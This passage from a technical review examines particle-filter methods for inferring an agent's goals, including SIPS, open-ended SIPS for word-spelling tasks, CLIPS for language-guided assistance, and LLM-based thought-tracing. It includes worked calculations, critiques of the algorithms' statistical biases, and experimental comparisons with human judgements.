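Intrusion Detection has only 20 goals because its designers chose 20 sets of attacks on up to 10 servers. An attacker who could target any non-empty set of those servers with one kind of attack would have 1,023 possible goals. If the attacker could use either, both or neither of two kinds of attack on each server, there would be about a million.

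Ten particles per goal would mean 10,230 particles for the 1,023 goals. If the times for Intrusion Detection grow in proportion to the number of particles, SIPS would take more than five hours to start and more than five minutes for each further step, and adding an eleventh server would double both times.

Order also matters when the agent builds a word, so nine blocks with different letters can form 623,448 strings of three to eight letters. A dictionary rules out nearly all of them, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still found 150 to 800 English words that an agent could spell with 9 to 11 blocks.

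Under the Kullback–Leibler rule, better guesses can greatly reduce the required sample size. With ten yes-or-no subgoals and a uniform proposal, D is 10 · ln 2, so the observer needs 1,024 samples. If the observer guesses each subgoal correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the number falls to 1 / 0.9¹⁰, or about 3. Matching that reduction with more computing power would require a 350-fold speed-up.

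### Changing the number of particles during a run

An observer may need many particles when the agent does something surprising and few while it walks down a corridor. Elvira, Míguez and Djurić (2015), in *Adapting the Number of Particles in Sequential Monte Carlo Methods*, adjust the number by testing whether the filter predicts observations well:

1. Before each observation, use the particles to simulate K fictitious observations.
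2. Count how many of them are smaller than the real one. If the filter is accurate, every count from 0 to K is equally likely.
3. After W steps, compare the counts with a uniform distribution using a chi-squared test.
4. Add particles if the p-value is low, remove some if it is high, and otherwise keep the same number.

With K = 3 and W = 20, each of the four possible counts should occur about five times. Suppose they occur 11, 5, 2 and 2 times. The test statistic is

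χ² = (6² + 0² + 3² + 3²) / 5 = 10.8

which gives a p-value of about 0.013. With a lower threshold of 0.05, the observer would add particles. Elvira and colleagues proved that the counts approach a uniform distribution as the number of particles grows, under conditions on the model. In simulations of a chaotic system with three variables, the method greatly reduced running time without loss of accuracy.

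The test transfers poorly to SIPS. Its proof requires continuous observations, while much of a PDDL state consists of true-or-false facts. Positions cause a different problem if the observer sees them exactly but keeps Gaussian noise in the model. Even when every particle is on the right square, each fictitious position has an even chance of falling below the real one. The number that fall below it is then close to half too often, which can lead to repeated increases in the number of particles, without limit. A window of 20 steps may also be as long as the whole path.

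A more serious difficulty is that the algorithm adds particles by resampling copies from the existing set, so it can't restore a goal that the set has lost. Elvira and colleagues also assume that the model is correct. If the agent makes a kind of mistake that the model doesn't include, the test may fail however many particles are used.

They also review methods that adapt the number of particles using the effective sample size, which they warn is uninformative once the filter has lost track of the target. Another method, the "alive" particle filter, may suit goal inference better. It keeps generating particles until a set number have non-zero weights. An observer could do the same for each goal, counting a particle as a success if it matches the agent's latest move. Getting three successes takes about 15 attempts when one plan in five fits, and about 105 when one in 35 does. The observer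 must include failed attempts when comparing goals; otherwise, a goal that needed 105 attempts would look as good as one that needed 15. The observer must also limit the number of attempts, because a wrong goal may never produce a match.

### A procedure for setting k

1. **Count the goals and check the planner.** If the plan is deterministic given the goal and G · B · T search iterations fit in the time available, list every goal and skip the remaining steps.
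2. **Estimate how often plans fit.** For each goal, simulate one path from the agent model and treat it as the real agent's. Then simulate a few hundred more and record the fraction f that stay close enough to keep their weight. Use recorded human paths as well if any exist, since simulated agents make only the mistakes in the model.
3. **Calculate the number per goal.** For a risk of failure δ, use m = ln δ / ln(1 − f), and start with k = m · G, divided evenly. Taking f from the whole path ignores the help from resampling, so this is a cautious starting point.
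4. **Compare it with the time limit.** Block Words took 2.46 seconds per further step with 50 particles, so a limit of one second would allow about 20 particles, or four per goal. If the calculation asks for many more, a better heuristic or proposal will probably help more than a faster computer.
5. **Repeat the run with different random seeds.** Run the filter at least ten times on the same path and record the spread in each goal's probability. The error falls with the square root of k, so halving the spread takes about four times as many particles. Then double k and check whether the average changes too, since all the runs may be missing the same goal.
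6. **Add fresh hypotheses when predictions fail.** If the average likelihood drops sharply during a run, start a second filter with new goals and run it through all the observations so far. To combine the two, weight each filter's goal probabilities by its number of particles times its estimate of the evidence. Unlike extra copies of the old particles, the second filter can restore a lost goal.

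## Proposing new goals when they cannot all be listed

When an agent could be spelling any English word, an observer can still guess possible goals from what the agent has just done. Someone who sees a friend boil a kettle, for example, thinks first of tea. Open-ended SIPS (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) guesses goals in this way. It is a particle filter that proposes new goals after every action and checks them against all the agent's actions so far.

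To guess a goal, the observer relies on subgoals that tend to occur together. Once the agent has achieved one subgoal, the observer draws the rest of the goal from a learned distribution of what usually goes with it. In Block Words, the agent builds from the bottom up, so a tower with N on top of G could be the end of "song". The observer completes the word with a character n-gram model, a table of how often letters appear next to short strings of other letters. Drawing a word this way takes about the same time no matter how many words there are.

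The observer also has to choose which tower to complete. It first considers the tower the agent has just added to, and chooses it if it looks enough like part of a word. Otherwise, the observer checks whether the agent was uncovering a block and, if so, completes a tower that could use that block. If neither applies, it picks a tower at random, favouring those that look like parts of words.

### One pass of the algorithm

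After each action aₜ, which leads to state sₜ, open-ended SIPS does the following:

1. Propose N new goals from Q(g | sₜ, aₜ), the distribution just described.
2. Simulate the plans of an agent with each new goal, from the first step to the present.
3. Give each new goal a weight, which is its joint probability with everything observed, divided by its proposal probability.
4. Extend the plans of the goals kept from earlier steps.
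5. Multiply the weights of those old goals by the probability of the latest action.
6. Resample the old and new goals together, down to N particles.
7. Merge identical particles and add up their weights.

In the group's later agent model, which this filter uses, a goal fixes the plan, so the joint probability in step 3 reduces to

Uₜ(g) = P(g) · ∏ P(aₖ | sₖ₋₁, g)

with the product running over all actions so far. The weight of a new particle is Uₜ(g) / Q(g | sₜ, aₜ).

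Merging therefore loses nothing, but resampling before merging can leave far fewer than N different goals. *Particle Filter Resizing* describes an alternative now available in GenParticleFilters.jl, the library Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used. If all the particles differ beforehand, the library's "optimal" method guarantees that the particles it keeps also differ. An observer who merges first and then uses this method gets N distinct goals for the same number of particles.

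### Why completing the word is not enough

Suppose the agent puts I on top of a tower that reads "nk". The observer thinks of the word "pink" and proposes it as the goal. The agent then puts T on top of P. "Pink" is still a natural completion of "ink", but an agent spelling it would be unlikely to cover P, the block it needed next.

From the "ink" tower, an agent that wants "pink" needs two more actions, picking up P and placing it. Picking up T instead makes the shortest route two actions longer, and then placing T on P adds another two. With β = 1, the value Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fitted, each of these actions is exp(−2), or 0.14, times as probable as the best one available. Together they reduce the weight of "pink" to about 2 per cent of what it would be if the agent had taken the best action each time.

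This example also shows why step 2 goes back to the start. After T lands on P, the observer may well complete "ink" as "pink" again. If the new particle had to explain only the next action, "pink" would return after every step with no penalty for earlier moves. Simulating the whole history counts the two wasteful moves against it again.

### Does the filter target the exact posterior?

The exact posterior is proportional to Uₜ(g), so the filter is correct if the expected weight on each goal is also proportional to Uₜ(g). If the observer proposes goal g with probability Q(g) > 0 and gives it weight Uₜ(g) / Q(g), its expected weight per draw is Q(g) · Uₜ(g) / Q(g) = Uₜ(g). Old particles also have the correct expected weights, because multiplying Uₜ₋₁(g) by the probability of the latest action gives Uₜ(g). The total expected weight on each goal, from old and new particles together, is therefore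 still proportional to Uₜ(g).

The argument fails for goals that the observer can't propose at every step. The expected total weight on a goal is

N · Uₜ(g) · (R₁(g) + … + Rₜ(g))

where Rₖ(g) is 1 if the observer could have proposed g at step k and 0 otherwise. The sum in brackets has to be the same for every goal, or the filter has the wrong target. Suppose the agent's towers allowed "tom" as a proposal at all 12 steps but "mother" at only six. The filter would then favour "tom" over "mother" by twice as much as Bayes' rule does, however many particles it had.

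The observer can avoid this problem by drawing 90 per cent of new goals from the towers and 10 per cent from the whole dictionary, and using the combined probability as Q. The observer can then propose any word at any step. If the dictionary draws follow the prior, no new particle can weigh more than ten times the likelihood of the agent's actions.

A second departure comes from the choice of tower. Several towers might lead to the same word, so Q(g) is a sum over towers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues divide instead by the probability of the word given the tower they picked. They state that this gives the right weight on average, but that is true only if every tower could have led to that word. If the observer picks one tower with probability 0.8 and another with 0.2, and each of two equally probable words can come from only one of them, the first word gets four times the expected weight of the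 second. In the formula above, Rₖ(g) becomes the probability of picking a tower that can lead to g.

This should happen often, since a tower usually fixes the last letters of the word. The observer can avoid it by calculating the whole sum, which takes little computation with a dozen blocks. As printed, the algorithm favours words that complete the first tower it checks, usually the one the agent has just added to. This bias may make the algorithm more like a person, but the resulting distribution is not the posterior.

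The code for steps 6 and 7 can introduce further errors. Resampling has to preserve the total weight, because the old particles' weights are compared with those of new particles, which cover the entire history. After 20 actions with a probability of 0.3 each, the new weights are typically below a billionth. If resampling reset every old weight to 1, a new goal would almost never be selected.

When GenParticleFilters.jl merges particles, it sums their weights and multiplies each sum by the number of particles remaining divided by the original number. This keeps the average weight the same but reduces the total, so ten particles merged into two would have a fifth of their former influence when the next batch arrives. The old estimate counts for less whenever its particles match, which slightly favours improbable goals. In a two-particle example where one goal should get probability 0.90 and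 the proposal already matches the posterior, adding two new particles after the merge gives that goal 0.888 on average.

Even with all of this corrected, the weighted particles match the posterior only on average, and only before the observer normalises the weights. With N = 1, normalising gives the particle a probability of 1 whatever its weight, so the answer depends heavily on the proposal. This dependence fades as N grows.

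### If the true goal never comes up

As in the original SIPS, a goal that never enters the set has a probability of zero, and the weights don't show that it is missing. But open-ended SIPS proposes new goals at every step, so a missed goal can still be added later. If each proposal has a 1 per cent chance of producing the right word, the chance of missing it throughout 12 steps is 79 per cent with two new particles per step and 9 per cent with 20.

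The word "chump" was an example of this in the experiment. The agent's moves made "jump" and "hump" look likely, and most people thought of "chump" only at the last judgement point. The filter with two particles also largely missed it until then. Exact inference, which included every word from the start, already gave "chump" a considerable probability two actions earlier, despite its low prior.

When a rarely proposed word is finally sampled, dividing by its small Q gives the new particle a very large weight, so the filter may suddenly put almost all its probability on that word.

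### The cost of starting from the beginning

At step t, the observer simulates N new goals over t steps. With a search budget of B, the new goals require

N · B · (1 + 2 + … + T) = N · B · T · (T + 1) / 2

search iterations over a run of T steps, so doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples the work. With 20 particles, a budget of 100 and 20 steps, that is 420,000 iterations, plus about 40,000 for the old goals. With 50 particles the total would be about 1.1 million, slightly more than it takes to list 500 goals and score them all.

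In practice the filter was much faster than listing every goal, because the observer can keep the result of each simulation. If "pink" comes up at step 7 and again at step 10, the observer only has to simulate steps 8 to 10. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that reusing calculations brings the running time close to linear in the number of steps. With reuse, the total work can't exceed that of listing every goal, since at worst the observer simulates each goal once.

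Forgetting old observations guarantees linear time. If the observer scores new goals on only the last five actions, scoring each one takes as long at step 50 as at step 5. But the old goals must be scored on the same five actions. Otherwise, a new goal is scored on five probabilities and an old one on fifty, which favors the new goal simply because it has fewer actions to explain. Forgetting also changes the inference, since "pink" could become a candidate again once more than five actions have passed since P was buried.

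The observer can also save time by proposing new goals less often, for example only when the average likelihood drops, or by updating plans every second step. A faster search algorithm helps too, and at low search budgets breadth-first search was two to five times as fast as A*.

### The experiment

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recruited 100 people in the United States and showed each of them 8 of 16 scenarios, so 50 people saw each scenario. Participants knew only that the agent was spelling an English word of three to eight letters with the blocks on screen. Whenever the animation paused, they could type as many guesses as they liked and delete old ones. The researchers gave each of a person's n current guesses a probability of 1/n.

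The scenarios came in four types. In the first, completing the latest tower was enough. The second included irrational alternatives like "pink". The third type was garden paths, where early moves suggested a plausible wrong word. The fourth used long or uncommon words, such as "wizard". Exact inference scored every word the blocks could spell, which ranged from 145 to 807 words. Another comparison model made the same proposals as open-ended SIPS, but kept no old guesses and did no filtering. The two sampling models used 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 particles, and the researchers averaged each over 10 to 100 runs.

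The researchers discarded 175 of the 800 responses. In 36, the person never updated their guesses, and in 139, the person added guesses without removing any. The researchers concluded that these people had misunderstood the task. Some may have, but others may have been reluctant to give up a guess, and excluding them would make people look quicker to drop wrong guesses than they are.

### How much it resembles people

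The main measure was intersection over union, which compares the model's probability for each word with people's and divides the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. If a model splits its probability equally between "take" and "make" while people split theirs equally between "take", "make" and "fake", the score is 0.5, so scores well below 1 can reflect fairly similar guesses.

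Open-ended SIPS scored 0.34 to 0.35, compared with 0.31 for exact inference and 0.30 to 0.32 for the proposals alone. Responses from two random halves of the participants overlapped by 0.44, so there is room for a better model. SIPS had its largest advantage with irrational alternatives, where it scored 0.36 to 0.39 and the other two methods scored at most 0.34.

In one of these scenarios the word was "stake". When the agent put block M on block F, people, exact inference and open-ended SIPS all shifted towards "take" and away from "make", which needs the M, and "fake", which needs the F. With the proposals alone, "make" stayed among the most likely words. This is good evidence that people consider whether a goal explains the agent's actions, and don't just complete words.

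The evidence that people resemble this filter is weaker. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write that the filter is closer to people than either rival on every measure. This is true with two particles but not always with more. With five, the filter's correlation with people was 0.761, slightly below the 0.768 of exact inference. On total variation distance, where lower is closer, the filter scored 0.48 to 0.49 with 5 to 50 particles, while the proposals alone did slightly better with 50, at 0.475.

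Using two particles also matched the variation between people best. The average guess can still contain more than two words, because the researchers compared the average over many runs with the average over many people. They also chose the number of particles and the type of proposal by their fit to these same people, which gives the filter more freedom to fit the data than exact inference has.

### How an approximation can beat exact inference

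Accuracy here is the average probability assigned to the true word across all judgement points, including early ones where hardly anyone could know it. In the main comparison, open-ended SIPS scored 0.15 to 0.18, exact inference 0.15 and people 0.14. The table shows results from a separate comparison of running times.

| Method | Particles | Seconds per action | Average probability of the true word | Standard deviation between runs |
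|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, breadth-first search | none | 7.3 | 0.153 | 0 |
| Exact, A* search | none | 38 | 0.186 | 0 |
| Open-ended SIPS, breadth-first | 2 | 0.08 | 0.177 | 0.218 |
| Open-ended SIPS, breadth-first | 20 | 0.44 | 0.173 | 0.069 |
| Open-ended SIPS, breadth-first | 50 | 0.95 | 0.178 | 0.049 |
| Open-ended SIPS, A* | 20 | 2.14 | 0.204 | 0.080 |
| Proposals only | 20 | 0.001 | 0.147 | 0.052 |

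The filter scores higher than the exact inference it approximates, which is possible because that inference is exact only for the observer's model. The researchers chose 16 words and designed the moves, and the model's word frequencies and Boltzmann agent may not describe those choices well.

The score also rewards an observer for putting too much probability on a few goals. Suppose an observer's well-founded probabilities for three words are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Reporting them gives an expected score of 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, while putting everything on the first word gives 0.5. The participants had the same incentive, because they earned 10 cents divided by the number of guesses if one was right. With these beliefs, guessing only the first word would earn 5 cents on average, and guessing all three would earn 3.3 cents.

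Random error alone wouldn't raise the average score, because runs that give the true word too much probability would cancel out those that give it too little. The proposal has to bias the errors towards the true word. Suppose exact inference gives the true word a probability of 0.15 and spreads half of the total probability over words that don't complete any current tower. A filter that never proposes those words gives the true word 0.30 if it is a completion and zero if it isn't. If it is a completion in 60 per cent of cases, the filter gives it 0.18 on average.

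Accuracy stayed near 0.18 and overlap with people at 0.34 when the number of particles rose from 10 to 50, although a filter that targets the exact posterior should move closer to an accuracy of 0.153 and overlap less with people as particles are added. Fifty particles may be too few for hundreds of words, but the proposal's uneven coverage could also produce this plateau. Comparing a run of several thousand particles directly with the exact probabilities would help to distinguish these explanations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared both methods with people and with the true word, which doesn't show how closely the filter matches the exact posterior.

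Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Research Statement*, says the method matches exact inference over as many as 800 goals and takes as little as 0.08 seconds per action. The average scores support this, but that speed is for two particles, where the probability of the true word varies from run to run by more than its own average. Because an assistant acts on a single run, twenty particles are a much better choice, and they still take under half a second. The two-particle average is also uncertain, since the main comparison gives a different value, 0.153, for what appear to be the same settings.

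The filter is most clearly useful in practice when the proposals are poor. When the observer completed a randomly chosen tower, the proposals alone gave the true word a probability of about 0.07, and filtering them with five or more particles raised it to about 0.16. The better planner helped exact inference more than extra particles helped the filter, so an observer with extra time should probably improve the search first.

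### Garden paths

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed the garden-path scenarios to mislead people and bottom-up guessing, but expected exact inference not to be misled. The results by scenario type don't fully match this expectation. The table shows the average probability of the true word, with ranges covering 2 to 50 particles.

| Scenario type | People | Exact inference | Open-ended SIPS | Proposals only |
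|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion is enough | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16–0.19 | 0.13–0.15 |
| Irrational alternatives | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17–0.23 | 0.13–0.16 |
| Garden paths | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12–0.15 | 0.14–0.15 |
| Uncommon words | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.12–0.17 | 0.10–0.12 |

Exact inference did worst on garden paths, and the proposals alone did about as well as the full filter. In one scenario the agent was spelling "mother", but its early moves pointed to "tom", "atom" and "custom". After eight actions, people, the two-particle filter and exact inference all still gave "atom" and "custom" a lot of weight, and exact inference had all three wrong words among its top five. The proposals alone had already shifted to words such as "her" and "other", because they carry over no earlier guesses.

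Some of the stickiness therefore comes from the model and would remain with unlimited computation. If early moves really are more probable under "atom", an observer reasoning correctly should believe "atom" for a while. The filter adds another kind of stickiness when an old guess survives because the observer hasn't yet proposed a better one. With only about four scenarios of each type, the differences in accuracy are weak evidence for either kind.

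People stuck to their early guesses longer than the filter did when it used many particles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people may look for new goals only when they need to, while open-ended SIPS looks for them at every step. They also note that people may forget old observations, which their model never does.

### Beyond words

The n-gram works because English spelling is regular and easy to learn from text. But ordinary word frequencies predicted people's guesses poorly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues got the best fit by flattening the frequencies with a temperature of 4, which under the usual definition makes a word that is 10,000 times as common only ten times as probable. They suggest learning the distribution from people's guesses instead.

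Other settings need another source of subgoal statistics. The authors propose extracting them from language models, or analysing the description of the world to find which subgoals are useful for which goals. The observer can correct for the resulting guesses only if the method produces each one with a known probability.

Cooking is a natural next test because recipes share ingredients and early steps. In a Princeton senior thesis, *Computational Models of Goal Inference in Open-Ended Domains*, Siegel (2025) built a cooking domain called Recipe-Graph and found that people's predictions of an agent's goal correlated with those of Bayesian models. This extends the claim about people to a less structured task, but not the claim about accuracy.

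Davidson (2025) removes the fixed list differently, by writing goals as small programs that combine simpler parts and can recognise partial success. The study collected goals people made up and demonstrations of them, and inferred an agent's goal from a few samples of its behaviour. Several newer systems use a language model to generate hypotheses. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), for example, the model receives all previous hypotheses before proposing more, which could help it avoid repeating guesses that have already failed.

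## Using instructions and hypotheses written in natural language

People often talk while they act, and an observer can treat both their words and their actions as evidence of their goals. If someone walks towards a locked door and says "Can you pass me the red key?", the observer estimates how likely a person with each hypothesized goal and plan would be to say that, and multiplies the hypothesis's weight by that probability. *Language-Aided State Estimation* (2025) points out that estimating this likelihood is the key step when a particle filter takes language as input. It is also the hard part, because people can phrase the same request in many ways.

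### Scoring an instruction

In cooperative language-guided inverse plan search (CLIPS), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues get this likelihood from a language model. They assume that the person makes a joint plan, which covers the assistant's actions as well as their own, and sometimes puts part of it into words:

1. The person works out how the two of them could reach the goal.
2. They look a few steps ahead and note the actions worth mentioning, such as picking up a key or unlocking a door.
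3. They choose a few of these actions at random and form a command, such as "hand over a key, where the key is red".
4. They express the command in everyday language.

The language model handles only the last step. Its prompt contains a dozen or more examples of commands with matching sentences, and it returns the probability of the observed sentence u given a command c. The observer doesn't know which command the person had in mind, so it adds up the possibilities. With π for the joint plan, the weight update is

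w ← w · P(a | s, π) · Σ P(u | c) · P(c | s, π)

where the sum runs over commands. If the person says nothing, only the action likelihood remains.

The action a is the person's alone, although the plan covers both the person and the assistant. If the assistant has stood still so far and counted its own inaction as part of the joint plan, it would start to favour goals for which the person needs no help.

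The update works equally well on a list of all the goals or on a set of particles. In their experiments, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues listed every goal, so their results don't show how sampling would affect accuracy.

### One request for a red key

The numbers in this example are invented. A maze has two red keys and three gems: yellow, blue and green. Each gem is equally likely to be the goal. The joint plan for yellow uses the red key on the left, the plan for green uses the right one, and the plan for blue needs no red key. The person takes two steps to the left and says "Can you pass me the red key?"

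For yellow and green, half of the possible commands ask only for a red key. The language model gives the sentence a probability of 0.02 after such a command and 0.0001 after any other. The likelihood of the sentence is therefore about 0.01 for yellow and green (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.0001) and 0.0001 for blue.

| Gem | Likelihood of the steps | Likelihood of the sentence | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
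| Yellow | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.85 |
| Blue | 0.30 | 0.0001 | 0.00003 | 0.01 |
| Green | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.14 |

The steps alone would leave yellow and blue tied at 0.46, and the sentence alone would leave yellow and green tied at just under one half. Together they make yellow clearly the most likely, so the assistant should fetch the key on the left. The language model doesn't need to determine which red key the person means, because the command specifies only the colour.

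A single sentence can outweigh many actions. Here it favours yellow over blue by 100 to 1. If the person misspoke and wants the blue gem, and each later step is twice as likely under blue, blue takes the lead after seven steps. If the language model had favoured yellow by 10,000 to 1, blue would need 14 steps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore used base models, OpenAI's curie and davinci-002, because models fine-tuned to follow instructions tend to give overconfident probabilities.

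### How much the words helped

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in a two-player maze with four gems and on 25 problems in VirtualHome, a simulated household with 6 to 12 possible goals per scenario. They also asked 100 people to judge the maze problems. The first two columns of results show the average probability of the true goal.

| Observer | Gem maze | Household | Correlation with people's goal judgements |
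|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | not tested | 0.10 |
| People | 0.67 | not tested | |

They also tried assistants that took the instruction literally, without considering the person's goal. In the maze, at most 65 per cent of the keys and doors these assistants chose were correct, compared with 97 per cent for CLIPS. When CLIPS remains unsure of the goal, it still acts sensibly by choosing the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals. In one problem with two red doors, the person asks for a red door to be unlocked, and CLIPS opens the one that leads to both likely gems.

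The researchers designed the experiment to favor methods that combine words and actions. Many instructions were deliberately ambiguous. The actions alone often revealed very little, so the action-only observer did barely better than guessing among four gems. To measure how much each assistant helped, the researchers simulated a person who followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes.

The comparison with GPT-4V is also out of date, and GPT-4V's failure is weak evidence about current models. It received only the last frame of each animation and often misread it, sometimes referring to keys that weren't there.

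An observer that only has to understand a few commands does not need a language model. *HINT-Blimp* (Koley, Greenberg et al., 2026) lets people steer a robotic blimp towards one of eight goals by pushing it or by saying "straight", "left", "right" or "back". A keyword classifier turns each command into a direction, and particles whose goals lie in roughly that direction gain weight. Five participants succeeded within five interactions in 86 of 100 trials when they could combine pushes and speech, and in 63 of 100 with speech alone.

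A command such as "go right" can be misleading if the person is only steering around an obstacle. Koley and colleagues therefore keep a minimum number of particles for every goal after resampling, so that one misleading cue can't eliminate the true goal. This adds a little probability to unlikely goals at each resampling, but they accept that as long as the minimum is small.

### Hypotheses written as sentences

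The hypotheses in CLIPS are formal goals and plans. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) introduces thought-tracing, an algorithm in which each particle is a sentence or two about what someone is thinking, such as "David believes there may be an apple in the stove".

The input is a story. A language model first divides it into events and actions, and notes what the character could perceive at each point. It then writes four hypotheses with equal weights. For each later event, the algorithm goes through up to four steps:

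1. **Propagation.** The language model rewrites each hypothesis in light of the story so far, including the character's latest action.
2. **Weighting.** If the character has acted, the language model rates how likely the action would be under each hypothesis. It chooses from six options, from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". The algorithm converts the ratings to numbers and normalises them.
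3. **Resampling.** If the effective sample size is low, the algorithm draws four hypotheses in proportion to weight.
4. **Rejuvenation.** If the hypotheses have become too similar in wording, the language model paraphrases them.

Finally, the language model summarises the weighted hypotheses for each event. The researchers add these summaries to the story and give the result to a language model, which answers questions about the character.

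### Better on beliefs than on goals

Kim and colleagues tested thought-tracing on four benchmarks. On ParaphrasedToMi, which asks about characters with true and false beliefs, tracing raised accuracy from 59.5 to 76.0 per cent for GPT-4o, from 57.3 to 71.3 for Llama 3.3 70B, from 54.8 to 74.3 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 57.3 to 74.3 for Qwen 2.5 72B. The best result for OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason at length, was 73.0. On FANToM, where a model must answer every question about a conversation correctly, tracing raised GPT-4o's score from 11.1 to 41.5 per cent, but the model reached 40.7 with chain of thought, which is reasoning step by step before answering.

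The results are much less encouraging for goal inference. MMToM-QA describes someone searching a home for an object, and about half of its questions ask what the person is looking for. The table shows percentage accuracy on those questions.

| Model | Alone | Chain of thought | Thought-tracing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.8 | 56.1 | 37.8 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.9 | 44.9 | 27.6 | 35.7 |
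| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.6 | 28.6 | 21.4 | 46.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 29.6 | 40.8 |

Thought-tracing by itself made all four models worse at identifying goals. Kim and colleagues write that it improved every model on every benchmark, but Llama's overall score on MMToM-QA also fell, from 47.0 to 44.0. The overall score of 56.0 reported for GPT-4o with chain of thought can't be right if it scored 82.3 on beliefs and 56.1 on goals. If those two figures are correct, chain of thought alone did about as well overall as chain of thought combined with thought-tracing, which scored 69.0.

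Kim and colleagues found that the poor results on goals often came from the same error. When a person kept coming across an object and leaving it there, the models often predicted that the person wanted it. Inverse planning gives the opposite answer, since someone who wanted the object would have taken it. In principle the ratings should correct this, because continuing to search is unlikely under the wrong hypothesis. But if all four hypotheses involve the same wrong object, they all get low ratings, and normalising makes their weights equal again.

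The researchers also removed parts of the algorithm to see how much each contributed. These are the changes in score, in percentage points.

| Model and part removed | ParaphrasedToMi | FANToM | MMToM-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, perception | −16.2 | −17.0 | −7.0 |
| GPT-4o, weights | −4.2 | 0.0 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, perception | −12.8 | −9.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, weights | −1.8 | −2.5 | −2.0 |
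| Gemini 1.5 Pro, perception | −19.5 | −20.8 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, weights | −4.3 | −5.7 | −9.0 |

On the first two benchmarks, most of the benefit comes from noting what the character perceived, which is separate from particle filtering. The weights help modestly in most cases. Kim and colleagues did not test the algorithm without resampling or rejuvenation, so it is unclear whether those steps help.

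### Which guarantees survive

Thought-tracing computes each hypothesis's weight without its model and proposal probabilities, because most commercial language models don't provide the probabilities of the text they produce.

This omission isn't necessarily a problem, since the two cancel in a bootstrap filter. The observer could treat the language model as the model of how a person's thoughts develop, provided it generates each hypothesis before receiving the latest action. In thought-tracing, the language model receives the action before generating the hypothesis and then rates that action, so the action counts twice.

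Suppose a person is equally likely to want tea or coffee, then takes an action that has a probability of 0.8 if they want tea and 0.2 if they want coffee. The correct probability of tea is now 0.8. A language model that has seen the action and judges it perfectly will write "tea" in 80 per cent of its hypotheses. Weighting those hypotheses by 0.8 and the others by 0.2 counts the action a second time. The total weights are then 0.64 for tea and 0.04 for coffee, which raises the estimated probability of tea to 0.94. Hiding the latest action from the model during propagation would fix this.

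The verbal ratings cause a different problem, because they don't have to add up to 1 over everything the person might do. In a kitchen with four cupboards, "She wants something from a cupboard" should give each cupboard a probability of about 0.25, while "She wants the mug on the left" might give the left one 0.9. When she opens the left cupboard, the odds of the specific hypothesis relative to the vague one should rise by a factor of 3.6. But a language model could reasonably rate the action "very likely" under both hypotheses, and then the odds would not change.

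Ratings are also coarse. In an example from *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), a language model gave every candidate goal the same score after one action, on the grounds that a single action wasn't enough to tell them apart. Weak evidence adds up over many actions, but not if the observer rounds it to zero each time. Small errors also multiply, so ratings that inflate the odds of a wrong hypothesis by 20 per cent at every action make those odds 38 times too high after 20 actions.

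Resampling is still unbiased with respect to the filter's weights, whatever they are. If the language model and the rating scale stay the same, and each rating multiplies the old weight, the particles still approach a definite distribution as their number grows. That distribution combines what the language model tends to write with how it tends to rate actions, and it isn't guaranteed to be close to the correct probabilities of the person's goals. Four particles are also too few to rely on a result about large numbers of particles. The average rating no longer estimates the probability of the observations, so an observer can't use it to compare separate filters.

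As printed, the thought-tracing formula doesn't meet the condition that weights be multiplied. It replaces the old weight with the new rating, so the filter loses earlier evidence unless it resamples between updates.

Paraphrasing hypotheses makes the text more varied without adding new goals. For example, "He wants an apple" and "He is looking for an apple" are the same hypothesis. If a paraphrase does change the meaning, there is no acceptance test, as there is in a Metropolis-Hastings move, to check whether the new hypothesis still fits the story.

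One way to recover more of the theory is to use the language model for the likelihoods and ordinary arithmetic for the rest. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) used GPT-4o to write 20 hypotheses about someone's taste in restaurants and estimate the probability of each possible action under every hypothesis. A program then made the action probabilities under each hypothesis add up to 1, which deals with the vague-hypothesis problem, and applied Bayes' rule.

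In their test, a person walks towards a Japanese restaurant, sees that it is closed, and goes back to a Chinese one. The method gave a probability of 48.4 per cent to the hypothesis that the person likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second. GPT-4o gave it 11.9 per cent with chain of thought and 1.2 per cent when asked directly. When the Japanese restaurant was open but the person still turned back, the method gave this hypothesis only 0.3 per cent.

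### Agent models written by a language model

A language model can also write the agent model, while a conventional program does the inference. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.0 Flash read the rules of a game and write them in PDDL, along with the goals and beliefs the player might have. Gemini also converted each picture into a formal state, one grid square at a time. A Bayesian engine that extends SIPS then inferred the player's goals, beliefs, preferences and costs.

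The engine was essential. On the food-truck task from Baker and colleagues, the system's estimates of the student's beliefs correlated at 0.80 with people's judgements. When Gemini answered directly from the model it had written, without the engine, the correlation was 0.03. OpenAI's o3 reached 0.52 from the pictures and instructions.

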